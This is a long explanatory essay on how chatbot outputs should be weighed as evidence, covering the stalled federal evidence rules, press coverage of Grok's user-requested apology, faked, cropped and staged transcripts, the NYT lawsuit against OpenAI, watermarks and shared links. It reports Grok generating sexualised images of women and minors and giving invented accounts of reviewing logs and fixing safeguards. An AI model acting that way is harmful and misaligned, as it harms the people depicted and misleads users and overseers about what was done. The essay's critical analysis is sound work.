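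Federal judges have seen few disputes of this kind. In a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, 15 of the 931 judges who responded had encountered a deepfake challenge, though fewer than half of those surveyed replied. Among respondents who had not faced such a challenge, 82% said they would want some initial evidence before looking into an allegation, as the draft rule would require.

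### Where the rules stand

On 7 May 2026 the committee agreed unanimously to keep studying Rule 707 instead of sending the revised draft out for more comments. *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* (Overley, 2026) called this a dramatic delay. The committee reported its decision to the June meeting of the Standing Committee, which oversees all the federal rules, and planned to discuss Rules 707 and 901(c) together in the autumn with AI specialists and trial lawyers.

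That discussion was due in October. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes its purpose as deciding whether either rule is necessary and, if so, how to write a workable one. Official notices in *Watch-Only Meeting on Court Evidence Rules Set for May* scheduled the committee's meeting for 15 October in Boston. On the same day, OpenAI told the judiciary that even future technology might not provide a scientific way to identify every fake, according to 林. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that Meta also warned about deepfakes in court. If detection is unreliable, judges need some other way to handle allegations of fakery, but a party who suspects a fake will also struggle to produce the initial evidence that Rule 901(c) would require.

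The rules may never take effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that disagreement over the burden on litigators, the speed of rulemaking and the definition of AI has slowed the project, and that officials are "inching toward mothballing" it. The Standing Committee, which would have to approve a second publication of Rule 707, next meets on 5 January 2027.

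The committee's chairman said in May that a rule published in the summer of 2026 could not take effect before 1 December 2028. On the same timetable, a rule published in the summer of 2027 could not take effect before December 2029. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) similarly estimated that Rule 707 was more than three years away at the earliest. Until a new rule takes effect, federal judges will have to decide under the existing rules whether a jury should see a chatbot's answer offered without an expert.

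## Journalists who quoted Grok's apology

In early January 2026, many news outlets reported that Grok had apologised for producing sexualised images of minors. An X user had asked Grok to write the apology, but the reports gave the impression that xAI, the company that makes Grok, had admitted a fault.

### How the apology came about

In late December 2025 X users were asking Grok to edit photographs of women, and sometimes of children, to show them in bikinis or underwear. Grok posted the results publicly, including an image of two girls. The London Economic's *Grok says 'Meesa so sorry' for sharing indecent images of young girls* (2026) describes what followed. A user asked Grok to estimate the girls' ages, and it put them in their early to mid teens. The user then asked about the legal consequences, and Grok listed prison terms and fines under US law. After that, the user asked for a "heartfelt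 apology note" about what had happened.

Grok's note, posted on 31 December in US time zones, expressed deep regret for an incident on 28 December. It estimated the girls' ages at 12 to 16, mentioned a possible breach of US law and ended, "xAI is reviewing to prevent future issues." The user had brought up the ages and the law in earlier questions, but nothing in the reported exchange supported the claim about a review.

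Other users then asked Grok for different versions of the apology. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* reproduces Grok's response to a request for "a defiant non-apology". The response included the line "It's just pixels, and if you can't handle innovation, maybe log off." Another user got the apology in the voice of Jar Jar Binks, a comic character from Star Wars.

Grok's replies to people who complained were no more consistent. On 1 January it told one user that it had "reviewed recent interactions" and that there were "isolated cases" of images showing minors in minimal clothing. The next day it told another that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". According to The Daily Beast, it told someone else that same day that it did not generate images of children in bikinis.

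### What the outlets published

Reuters quoted the replies about isolated cases and lapses in *Grok says safeguard lapses led to images of 'minors in minimal clothing'* (Mishra and Sriram, 2026). The article attributed everything to Grok, but a reader could easily take "Grok says" to mean that the company had said it. Newsweek's headline was "Elon Musk's Grok Apologizes After Generating Sexual Image of Young Girls". The Hill's *Musk's AI chatbot Grok apologizes after generating sexualized image of young girls* (2026) mentions in the article, but not in the headline, that a user had asked for the apology.

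CBS News' *Grok chatbot allowed users to create digitally altered photos of minors* reported that Grok had "independently taken some responsibility", the opposite of what happened. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Faces Criticism* went further and attributed an apology to the people behind the chatbot.

Experts whom reporters asked for comment also attributed Grok's words to xAI. Stefan Turkheimer of RAINN, an American organisation that campaigns against sexual violence, told CBS News that xAI was minimising the harm by calling the cases "isolated". Grok had generated that word, and xAI had never used it.

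He had good reason to object to the word. Fortune (2026) reported that the nonprofit AI Forensics had examined 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. Thirty showed young women or girls, who appeared to be 18 or younger, in bikinis or transparent clothes. The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million Grok images between 31 December and 8 January. At the same rate, about 6,600 of those would be similar images. The estimate is rough because the periods differ and the sample may not be typical.

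Some outlets were more careful. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) put "apology" in quotation marks and reported that a user's request had produced it, although its opening sentence still described Grok as admitting to the images. Futurism called the apologies "almost certainly complete hokum".

Reuters later replaced its headline and much of its story. The new version, *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026), drops Grok's statements and reports what Grok did. Reporters reviewed ten minutes of public requests on 2 January and counted 102 attempts to put people in bikinis. Grok fully complied with at least 21. This is far better evidence than a confession, because the reporters looked at the requests and images themselves. Techdirt noted that most of the other headlines were still online several days later.

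### What the company said

xAI answered press enquiries with an automatic email that read "Legacy Media Lies". The Canadian broadcaster CTV News asked whether a spokesperson or the AI had written Grok's statement, and got the same email.

X, which Elon Musk also owns, did comment, posting from its Safety account that it removes illegal material and permanently suspends accounts. It also warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. X blamed users in these posts, and the parts quoted in the press did not mention a failure of Grok's safeguards.

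On 8 January X limited Grok's image generation to users who pay for some premium features. The following week X said it would stop people from prompting Grok's account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Huo reported for NPR that Musk blamed lapses on "adversarial hacking".

The images showed that safeguards had lapsed, as Grok said, but its claim that xAI was "urgently fixing" them was doubtful. Techdirt quotes a WIRED count from 6 January, four days after Grok's reply, that found at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or various states of undress in under five minutes. xAI's engineers may have been working on the problem privately, but Grok's reply was not evidence that they were.

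### Why a chatbot is a poor witness to its own conduct

Grok has no memory of what it wrote to other people and works only from its training and the text it is given. Its apology could describe the picture of the two girls because the conversation was about that picture. The apology could also promise a review even if Grok had no information about one, because company apologies usually promise a review and a model trained on many of them will tend to do the same.

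Grok wrote "I've reviewed recent interactions," which it could have done only with access to its past posts. It may have searched X and found users' complaints, but its reply listed no posts, and its denial a day later suggests that it was not consulting a reliable record. Models also lack a record of their own training. An article in Tech Policy Press notes that Gemini cannot look up whether a particular book was in its training data, so it is no better a source on this than on what Anthropic used to train Claude.

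The other problem is that Grok wrote an apology when a user asked for one and a refusal to apologize when a user asked for that. It would presumably have done so whatever xAI thought. The apology was therefore about equally likely whether or not xAI was sorry, which makes it worthless as evidence of xAI's attitude.

A chatbot's account could be informative if it had access to its logs. If Grok could retrieve its own posts and listed them with times and links, readers could check them. But the logs would show only what Grok generated. Anyone trying to learn why its safeguards let the images through would need the engineers' records of changes to the model, its filters and its instructions.

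A model can sometimes report what its system prompt says, since that text is part of its input. The report is more credible if the model quotes the same passage to several people who asked in different ways, because an invented passage would probably vary.

### Grok's explanations of its suspension

Five months earlier, Grok's account had provided a clear demonstration of the problem. X suspended it on 11 August 2025, for less than half an hour according to users. Gizmodo (2025) collected three incompatible explanations that Grok gave afterwards:

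- X had suspended it over "inappropriate posts", which xAI had since removed.
- X had suspended it for stating that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza.
- There had been no suspension, and the rumour was "likely misinformation".

Gizmodo could not verify the screenshots showing the explanation about Gaza, but AFP's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* also quotes that explanation. Grok's replies to an AFP reporter included the statements that a July update had loosened its filters and that "Musk and xAI are censoring me." Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and wrote that Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended".

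People could quote Grok as evidence either for or against censorship. Musk had an interest in playing the matter down, so his word doesn't settle why X suspended the account. He was right, though, that Grok had no information about the reason unless it was in its instructions or in posts it could find. AFP also mentions that David Caswell, an AI expert, asked Grok in May 2025 who had tampered with its system prompt. Grok named Musk as the "most likely" culprit, which anyone who followed the news could have guessed.

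Gizmodo itself may have confused the chatbot with the company. It reported that X had given "inappropriate posts" as the reason, but the article quotes that phrase only from Grok's reply, and AFP reported that X had given no official explanation.

### When the company did use Grok's account

Reporters had some excuse for thinking that an apology from Grok's account came from xAI, because one apparently had six months earlier. After Grok posted antisemitic comments and praise of Hitler in July 2025, a long statement appeared on the account, beginning "First off, we deeply apologize for the horrific behavior that many experienced."

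NewsNation's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy* attributes the apology to xAI, though its headline credits Grok. xAI blamed an update to code that ran before the language model received its input. It said outdated code had made Grok susceptible to existing posts on X, including extremist ones, for 16 hours, and that it had removed the code and would publish the new system prompt.

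This statement showed signs that people had written it. It referred to Grok in the third person, named a specific cause and made a promise that outsiders could check. But a chatbot can imitate all of that, and one of Grok's January replies also used "we". The best clue to authorship was that the January apology appeared in a thread directly below a user's request for it. Anyone who saw only a screenshot or a quotation would have missed that. X could remove the doubt by keeping company statements off the chatbot's account, or by labelling posts that staff write.

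### Whether such quotation lets a company avoid answering

Molloy (2026), in *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*, argues that headlines like these misuse a verb, and that "Grok says" leads readers to believe somebody at xAI has identified the problem and is dealing with it. The executives who decided how the product would work then face less pressure to explain themselves, and the company gets credit for a response it never made. Molloy would have led with xAI's refusal, under a headline such as "xAI Responds to CSAM Reports With 'Legacy Media Lies'" (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material).

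Techdirt makes the same case more angrily and calls the reporting a lie. Carelessness is more likely, since The Hill and The Daily Beast both told readers about the user's request. Ars Technica's reporting supports the critics on the facts, as its reporter checked the accounts of Grok, xAI, X Safety and Musk and found no official acknowledgement as of 2 January.

The critics' argument doesn't depend on Grok's lack of feelings, though they strongly emphasize that it has none and so cannot be sorry. Even a conscious and sincere chatbot would have been a bad source on xAI's plans unless someone at xAI had told it about them.

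Nobody has shown that the headlines eased the pressure on xAI. French ministers reported X to prosecutors on 2 January, the day of the first Reuters story. India demanded a report within 72 hours, and Britain's media regulator urgently contacted X. These officials evidently did not think an apology had closed the matter. Ordinary readers may have been more easily misled, but this is a guess.

Lorenz (2026), in *Is anyone going to take accountability for this?*, quotes a defence of the reporters from the technology journalist Casey Newton, who had "some sympathy" for those who had asked the company for comment, got an insult, and were left with only Grok's reply. Lorenz answers that this is like quoting headlines from Google's search results as Google's official position. The comparison is a little unfair, because xAI built Grok to write replies under its own name on a sister company's platform,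 and is answerable for what it posts. But being responsible for a post doesn't make it a statement of the company's views. Reporters could have published xAI's email as the company's response, as Reuters did even in the first version of its story.

### A chatbot as the BBC's image expert

Journalists also use chatbots as expert witnesses. After a small earthquake in north-west England on 3 December 2025, a picture circulated that seemed to show severe damage to Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail stopped trains over the bridge for about an hour and a half while engineers inspected it. Abo Marq (2025), in *U.K. Rail Disruptions After AI-Generated Image of Bridge Collapse Circulates*, reports that 32 trains were affected.

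A BBC reporter went to the bridge and found it undamaged. A BBC journalist also ran the picture through a chatbot, which GDN Online said helped to identify "key spots that may have been manipulated". The visit and the engineers' inspection proved that the picture was false. The chatbot's output added little, since chatbots are unreliable for checking whether a picture is genuine.

AFP (2025) describes a picture that appeared to show a missing man in Portugal. Google's AI mode called it authentic, but AFP's fact-checkers found the person who had made it with Google's own AI. Alon Yamin of Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, told AFP that chatbots often give inconsistent assessments of such images.

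Abo Marq's summary nevertheless says the BBC refuted the picture "after running it through a chatbot". A reader could conclude that professionals check pictures by asking a chatbot, and so not visit the bridge. Naomi Owusu, who runs a publishing platform for live news, gave the Metro newspaper more useful clues, such as a metal fence that normally stands at the site but was missing from the picture. Anyone can look for the fence in an earlier photograph.

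### What newsroom rules say

The Associated Press (AP) had a rule that would have prevented the January headlines. In *Standards around generative AI*, Barrett told AP staff in 2023 to treat the output of any generative AI tool as "unvetted source material". Under that rule, a reporter who read that xAI was reviewing the matter would have had to confirm it with xAI. According to Meir's *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*, the AP Stylebook, which many American newsrooms follow, added advice the same year to avoid language that attributes human characteristics to AI systems. The phrase "Grok apologizes" goes against that advice.

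AP has since revised its standards. MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026) reports that journalists may use AI for early research, translation and summaries, but it cannot replace source verification or fact-checking. The BBC's guidance is stricter, at least as Broadcast's *Corporation AI leads lift the lid on soon-to-be-published guidance* described it before publication. It ruled out generative AI for factual research and news stories, which, read literally, would forbid asking a chatbot about the bridge.

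Most of these rules govern journalists who use chatbots as tools. They give less guidance on a chatbot's public post that has become news. Columbia Journalism Review's *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026) draws on interviews with editors and managers at Reuters, Bloomberg, Axios and other organisations, whose advice covers training, labelling and human review but not quotation. The Stylebook's 2026 edition has an expanded chapter on AI, but the additions listed in *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush, 2026) are "AI agent", "AI slop" and "vibe coding".

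Another article in Columbia Journalism Review suggests treating a chatbot like an erratic human source, useful for tips but never sufficient alone, and telling readers how the reporter got the information. For the Grok story, that would have meant printing the user's request beside the reply. The Hill did this in its article, but many people read only the headline, so a rule on quoting chatbots would have to cover headlines too.

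Enforcement of journalism codes varies. In Britain, *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?*, by the press regulator IPSO, confirms that readers can complain to it about suspected AI-generated content or sources under its existing code. In the United States, the Society of Professional Journalists is revising its code of ethics for the first time in 12 years, and *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code* (Noveck, 2026) reports that AI was the first reason. The society's committee met in June to work on the 967-word draft, but the society cannot force anyone to follow the code.

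## Faked, cropped and staged transcripts

Grok did post the apology that journalists quoted in January 2026. In other disputes, people have shown text that no chatbot generated, or real chatbot text without the part of the conversation that explains it. The way to expose a misleading transcript depends on what is false about it.

A faked transcript contains text that the chatbot never generated. A cropped transcript contains real text, but the person sharing it has removed or changed the prompt or other parts of the conversation. A staged transcript shows a real conversation, perhaps in full, but the user arranged the answer beforehand with hidden instructions, such as custom instructions to always take one side.

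| Type | Checks that help | Checks that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Faked | The company's logs, or a shared link | Looking for signs of image editing |
| Cropped | Reading the whole conversation | Confirming that the chatbot generated the words |
| Staged | Seeing the account's settings, or trying the same prompt many times on a fresh account | A shared link, which doesn't show custom instructions |

A forger can fake a chatbot transcript without editing an image. Ordinary web browsers include tools that let anyone rewrite the text of a page on their own screen. Checking a screenshot or screen recording of the rewritten page for signs of editing won't reveal the forgery, because neither has been altered.

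### The Golden Gate Bridge answer

On 14 May 2024 Google introduced AI Overviews to all its American users. These are summaries by a language model that appear above the ordinary search results. Within days people were posting screenshots of absurd ones. The New York Times' *Google’s A.I. Search Errors Cause a Furor Online* (2024) describes one that recommended mixing glue into pizza sauce, apparently taken from an 11-year-old joke on Reddit, and another that recommended eating a rock a day, taken from the satirical site The Onion.

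Google later acknowledged that both of these were real. For Tom's Hardware's *17 cringe-worthy Google AI answers demonstrate the problem with training on the entire web*, a reporter typed in the queries and took all 17 screenshots between 15 and 25 May. Some of the queries came from posts on X, so the reporter was also testing whether those posts were genuine.

In another widely shared screenshot, Google appeared to answer a search about feeling depressed with a Reddit user's suggestion to jump off the Golden Gate Bridge. The Times at first reported the answer as real. On 24 May it published a correction saying that, according to a Google spokeswoman, the result was fake and had never appeared. The corrected article uses the screenshot as an example of users doctoring results to outdo one another.

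Other outlets repeated the story after the correction. Four days later, the Australian news site The New Daily (2024) included the bridge among the advice that users "have received". Live Science's *Google's AI tells users to add glue to their pizza* called it "a particularly egregious example", though it wrote only that the overview "appeared to suggest" jumping. Quartz reported the answer as real and, a few sentences later, quoted Google's statement that the results about depression had never appeared, without addressing the contradiction.

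The image was apparently still circulating in September. Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note* (2024) preserves a note that a Community Notes volunteer proposed on September 19, which called a shared image doctored and cited a Snopes fact-check.

The fake was easy to believe because it resembled real errors. Google had already presented one Reddit joke as advice, and this looked like another. Reporters still needed to see the result themselves or find somebody who had.

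### How far to trust Google's denial

Liz Reid, the head of Google search, responded on 30 May in Google's *AI Overviews: About last week*. She wrote that people had shared a very large number of faked screenshots, and that dangerous answers about depression, smoking while pregnant and leaving dogs in cars "never appeared".

Google had an obvious interest in the screenshot being fake, since a recommendation of suicide would have damaged it far more than a recipe with glue. In *Some goofy results from ‘AI Overviews’ in Google Search*, Willison writes that he has heard that AI companies internally use the term "screenshot attacks" for bugs whose main danger is an embarrassing screenshot. This is hearsay, but companies clearly care about such screenshots, and calling one fake is an easy way to limit the damage.

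Reid's denial is still decent evidence. Google could search its own records, which outsiders couldn't, and the denial was specific enough that one leaked record could have disproved it. The post also admitted the errors about glue and rocks, and acknowledged that overviews had broken Google's content policies on fewer than one in every 7 million different queries that produced an overview. These admissions add less to her credibility than they otherwise would, because reporters already had their own screenshots of the best-known errors. Google's case would be stronger if the post had explained how the company searched its records.

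The Times' correction therefore relied on Google, which had a stake in the matter, instead of an anonymous poster. That was an improvement, because Google was in a position to know. The correction also attributed the claim to the spokeswoman, so readers could decide how far to trust her.

### Why failing to get an answer again proves little

Reid advised anyone who came across the dangerous screenshots to run the search themselves. This was an unreliable test because Google was changing its results. The same post announced more than a dozen technical changes, including limits on satire and forum posts and on which queries would produce an overview. Tom's Hardware reported that Google was also blocking the most controversial queries by hand, and warned readers that they might not get the same answers or any AI answer.

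The size of the change is known for one small set of queries. When Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, introduced the feature, he and his colleagues showed six queries that the public could try. The New York Times' *Google Rolls Back A.I. Search Feature After Flubs and Flaws* (2024) reports that only one still produced an overview when the newspaper tested them a few weeks later. A sceptic using Reid's test would have found no overview for five searches that Google had advertised.

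Suppose a reader thinks a screenshot is equally likely to be real or fake. Suppose also that a real overview fails to reappear five times in six, as with Pichai's queries, and that a fake one never appears.

Probability that the screenshot is fake, given one failure: 1 / (1 + 5/6) = 55%

The test has raised the reader's estimate from 50% to 55%. Embarrassing answers probably disappeared faster than the ones Google chose to show off, which would make a failure even less informative.

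Reproducing a chatbot's answer is much stronger evidence than failing to reproduce it, at least when the answer is peculiar. Nobody would expect a search engine to recommend glue, so a reporter who gets that answer has good reason to think the earlier screenshots were real. Reproducing a bland answer, such as that exercise is healthy, is weak evidence because any chatbot would give it even if the original screenshot were forged.

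A system can repeat an odd answer because it draws on news coverage of that answer. In June, Fortune (2024) reported that The Verge had asked Google about glue and pizza and received the same advice, now with a citation to a Business Insider article about the error. Coverage of a fake screenshot could in principle lead a system to give the invented answer. Fortune's reporters got no overview from several searches about pizza, cheese and glue, which again shows how much the result depends on who tests, when, and with what words.

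Voice assistants provide an even plainer counterexample. In early 2024 a video spread in which Amazon's Alexa endorsed the chemtrails theory, that the trails behind aircraft are chemicals being secretly sprayed on the population. Lead Stories (2024) asked Alexa the same question, "what are they spraying in our skies?", on 18 January, and it replied that it didn't know. An investigator with only this result might have called the video a fake, but Amazon had confirmed that it was authentic and had since changed Alexa's answer.

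### Conversations with parts missing

In 2026, AFP checked a ChatGPT conversation that a Facebook user had shared in support of the chemtrails theory. AFP could not reproduce the answer, and the post left out context. The missing context is the better reason to disregard the post, because the failure to reproduce the answer may have had innocent causes, such as sampling, a newer model or the user's memory settings.

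A small crop can reverse the meaning of an answer. If somebody asks ChatGPT to summarise what believers in chemtrails think, an accurate reply will describe planes spraying chemicals. If the prompt is cropped out, the reply looks like ChatGPT's own opinion. Cropping out an earlier message that asked it to write as a character in a novel, or to assume for the sake of argument that the theory is true, would have the same effect. In each case the company's logs would show that ChatGPT generated every word, so someone who checked only whether the text was authentic would accept the transcript.

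Readers can look for signs that something is missing, such as a reply that answers a question nobody appears to have asked, but these are easy to crop out too. Asking the poster for the rest of the conversation is more useful, and it takes little effort to share. Someone may refuse because it includes private matters, but refusing to show even the prompt gives readers good reason to suspect that the prompt would undermine the poster's point.

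People can also put together a misleading transcript openly. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, published a conversation with LaMDA, the company's dialogue model, as evidence that it was sentient. The transcript attracted worldwide attention for passages such as LaMDA's statement, quoted in a Euronews (2022) heading, that death "would scare me a lot". Google put Lemoine on leave.

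Lemoine (2022) explained at the top of *Is LaMDA Sentient?* that he and a colleague had held the interview over several sessions and edited the parts together. He wrote that they had changed some of their own prompts for readability, marking these "edited", but had never changed LaMDA's responses. TweakTown counted nine conversations, four on 28 March 2022 and five the next day. According to Business Insider's *The transcript used as evidence that a Google AI was sentient*, a document leaked to the Washington Post included a note that parts had been edited "for readability and flow".

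Lemoine disclosed these changes, so he did not deceive anyone who read the note, but his edits removed information readers need. Readers see a moved reply as a response to the text now before it, which LaMDA may not have been given when it produced the reply. The word "edited" marks which prompts changed but not what they originally said, so readers can't tell how far the original prompts invited LaMDA to describe itself as a person.

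Leaving the responses unedited was also a limited safeguard, because Lemoine and his colleague chose which parts of nine conversations to include, and that selection could change the impression readers got. Google had not released LaMDA to the public, so outsiders could not repeat the interview, and the only useful check was to read the nine original logs.

Even the complete logs would have provided little evidence about whether LaMDA was sentient, because a model trained on human writing will tend to express a fear of death in such a conversation whether or not it has feelings. But they could have settled the narrower dispute about whether LaMDA or its interviewers raised the subject of its feelings.

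### Staged answers and the lawsuit against OpenAI

Staged answers are the hardest to expose from the outside. A user can tell a chatbot in its custom instructions to call a certain politician a liar, then open a new conversation and ask a neutral question. The prompt is visible, the answer is real, and even a shared link would show no sign of the instructions. Other people who try the same prompt will mostly get a different answer, but a change to the model could also explain that. Repeating the prompt many times on the day of the post, from accounts with no custom instructions or memory, gives a reasonable indication of whether the answer was staged, because a chatbot that tends to answer that way should do so at least sometimes. Only the account holder or the company can show the settings.

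The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023 and presented examples of a model reproducing its articles almost word for word. OpenAI replied in February 2024 that the Times had paid someone to exploit "a bug" with "deceptive prompts", according to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025). The Times called the accusation "as irrelevant as it is false". Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI’s Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024) reports that, according to the newspaper, the opening words or sentences of an article had been enough to make the model produce the rest.

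The outputs that the Times presented in court differ from a staged screenshot because the Times disclosed how it had prompted the model. The dispute was about what such outputs prove. If a model receives the first sentences of an article and continues with the exact paragraphs that follow, it must have learned those paragraphs or looked them up on the web, since they weren't in the prompt. An unusual prompt therefore doesn't weaken the evidence that the model had memorised the article. The Times also argued that ChatGPT competes with its journalism. The prompt matters a great deal to that argument, because few readers would paste in the start of an article they couldn't read in order to get the rest.

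Despite OpenAI's accusation, Judge Sidney Stein let the main claims continue in April 2025, though he dismissed others. The parties then fought over evidence of what ordinary users do. The publishers, now joined by several other news companies, asked for a sample of 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered 20 million, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI later resisted handing over even those on privacy grounds, and lost. The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats to the New York Times* lists checking whether evidence had been manipulated among the reasons for wanting the logs.

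The results appear in OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed on 4 September in support of its request for a ruling without a trial. The table gives the brief's account of four tests, the last run by the publishers' own experts.

| Test | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search of real users' conversations | 20 million conversations | 24 verbatim reproductions |
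| Prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles | Over 68,000 answers | No reproductions |
| "Adversarial" prompts aimed at 19 articles | Over 9,400 prompts | On average 2.3% of an article's content |
| "Forced" tests by the publishers' experts | Over 250 million prompts | Parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles, and on average under 4.4% of each of those |

The brief is advocacy, and it describes the publishers' tests in OpenAI's terms. But in real users' conversations, the experts for the Times and the Daily News group found a rate of 0.00011%, almost the same as the 0.00012% that OpenAI's expert found. Agreement between opposing experts is much better evidence than either figure alone, so OpenAI was largely right that the outputs in the lawsuit did not represent normal use.

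A rate of 24 in 20 million is about one conversation in 830,000. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that over a billion people use its models each week. If each had a single conversation, even that low rate would produce about 1,200 conversations a week containing a verbatim reproduction. According to the brief, though, the longest passages the experts found were 29 and 43 words, far shorter than the long extracts in the lawsuit.

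The forced tests support the publishers on the other question, whether the models have stored article text, because they recovered some of it. The experts used non-public models and special configurations, so the tests are weak evidence of what readers see, but they are a reasonable way to find out what a model has stored. The Times alone claims more than 6 million articles, so a share near 2.6% could mean that parts of over 150,000 articles are recoverable.

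Like Google, OpenAI had changed its product in the meantime. It added a filter to block the reproduction of books and news articles, so a failure to repeat the Times' 2023 results on a later ChatGPT would show little. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI in March to produce 88 million more logs from before the filter existed. By September, according to PPC Land, the two sides' experts had identified 68 alleged reproductions in 108 million conversations, which matches the two sets of logs combined. If the filter were the main reason for the low rate, the older logs should have contained many more reproductions. The experts may not have searched both sets equally thoroughly, so this comparison is only suggestive.

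No court has yet decided how much weight the engineered outputs carry as evidence. The publishers left their claims about ChatGPT's outputs out of their request for summary judgment, saying these can't go forward against OpenAI until the court rules on a pending request for sanctions. OpenAI's list of court documents, which goes up to 30 October 2026, includes no ruling on the September motions. On its website, OpenAI still accuses the Times of manipulating prompts "to manufacture forced regurgitation".

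### When a company calls a genuine answer fake

Fakes also make it easier to dismiss a real answer, which is the liar's dividend that came up in the case of the photographs from Minab. Companies are especially able to do this because they hold the logs and can change the product before anyone else tests it.

A company can raise doubts without alleging a forgery. Lara Levin, the Google spokeswoman who rejected the bridge screenshot, also told the Times that Google had seen examples "that were doctored or that we couldn't reproduce". Putting the two together encourages readers to treat answers that Google couldn't reproduce as fake. Google was changing its results that week, so some of those answers may well have been real. Google later said the depression answer "never appeared", which is a far stronger claim. Reporters who receive a denial should therefore ask whether the company searched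 its logs for the query or only ran it again.

Google also complained of cropping when the Guardian published an investigation in which health experts criticised misleading medical answers in AI Overviews. It said many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots", according to Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian: Google AI Overviews Gave Misleading Health Advice*. This could be a good objection, since a warning may have appeared just below the part shown. But an incomplete screenshot can still show a false sentence, and a correct sentence further down doesn't undo the harm to someone who had already stopped reading. If the missing part changes the meaning, Google can publish the complete answer.

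A member of the public with a screenshot usually has less evidence to offer than the Times, which needed a lawsuit and a judge's order to see OpenAI's logs. Someone who used a chatbot can reopen the saved conversation in front of a reporter, which makes a faked page much harder to pass off but doesn't rule out staging. A search overview normally isn't saved in the user's account, so someone who took a single screenshot of a dangerous one may have no way to prove a week later that it appeared.

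## Shared links, signed transcripts and citation rules

Someone who shows a chatbot's answer usually controls the only record of it, so the answer is easy to fake, crop or stage. Technical remedies give part of that record to someone else, usually the chatbot's company. Under citation rules, the person quoting keeps the record but is expected to give enough detail for readers to try the question themselves.

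### Watermarks

A company can watermark its model's text, without any action by the user, by hiding a statistical pattern in the choice of words. In one well-known design, a secret key splits the vocabulary in half before each word, differently every time, and the model is made slightly more likely to choose from one half. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can check for it by counting how many words come from the favoured halves. Google began marking Gemini's text with a related method, SynthID, in 2024.

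Editing weakens the pattern. Suppose, with invented figures, that a watermarked model picks words from the favoured half 70% of the time, while ordinary writing does so 50% of the time. A 200-word answer has about 140 favoured words instead of 100, a count that ordinary writing would almost never reach by chance. If someone replaces half of the words, the count falls to about 120, which ordinary writing would reach roughly three times in a thousand. An unedited 25-word quotation has 17 or 18 favoured words, and between 2% and 5% of ordinary passages would score as high.

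The pattern also depends on the wording rather than the claim, so deleting "not" from a long answer can reverse its meaning and hardly change the count. A positive test therefore shows that a passage came mostly from the model, but it doesn't show that the model wrote the disputed sentence or what the prompt was.

### What a shared link proves

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ* presents links as a replacement for the "old and burdensome method of sharing screenshots". Links are also better evidence, because a reader who opens one gets the text from OpenAI's own website. Someone who edits a page in a browser and takes a screenshot of it can't provide a link to the altered text.

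A shared link from a personal ChatGPT account shows a snapshot of the conversation. According to OpenAI, messages added later do not appear unless the user updates the link. Images and uploaded files can appear, but the user's name normally does not. Links from business and school accounts open only for members of the same organisation, so most readers of a public argument cannot check them.

A shared ChatGPT link leaves out custom instructions. OpenAI says that earlier versions of a user's instructions remain in the chat history after the user changes them, so it could fix this fairly easily. With the user's permission, a shared page could display the instructions that applied to the chat, or it could at least show that there were some. Google already offers something similar for Gems, which are customised versions of Gemini. It says that a person sharing a chat with a Gem can choose to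 include the Gem's instructions.

A genuine link can also mislead by omission. The security company Kaspersky (2025) found criminals buying search advertisements that led to a shared conversation on ChatGPT's real website. The page looked like a guide to installing an OpenAI product on a Mac, but its instructions installed software that steals passwords. The attackers had prompted ChatGPT to write the guide, then trimmed the conversation until only the instructions remained. The address correctly showed that ChatGPT had generated the text, but many people would have taken this to mean that OpenAI endorsed it.

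ChatGPT's shared links don't expire, but the creator can remove one at any time by deleting the link, the conversation or the account. Someone losing an argument can therefore withdraw the evidence. An opponent can guard against this by continuing the shared conversation, which saves a separate copy in the opponent's own account that the deletion doesn't affect. The creator could also change the title, according to OpenAI's mid-2026 help page *How to Update a Shared Link*, so the chatbot may not have written it.

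Anthropic's links to conversations with Claude work a little differently. The table compares personal accounts, based on Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats* and *Share and unshare chats*.

| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| What the user can share | The whole conversation or one response | The whole chat up to that moment |
| Files the user attached | Can appear | Left out |
| Whether viewers can continue the chat | Yes, in a copy of their own | No |
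| When the link stops working | When the creator deletes it | When the creator turns it off |

Claude's links are harder to crop, since Anthropic's pages describe no way to share a single response. But the links omit attached files, which is a serious gap because a user could attach a document full of false claims, ask Claude to summarise it, and share a link in which Claude appears to make those claims unprompted. The links also hide the raw data that Claude retrieved from some connected tools, so a reader may be unable to check what an answer relied on.

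Google deletes public links to Gemini chats after six months by default. That is long enough for an argument on X but too short for a footnote in a book or for most lawsuits.

### Shared chats in search results

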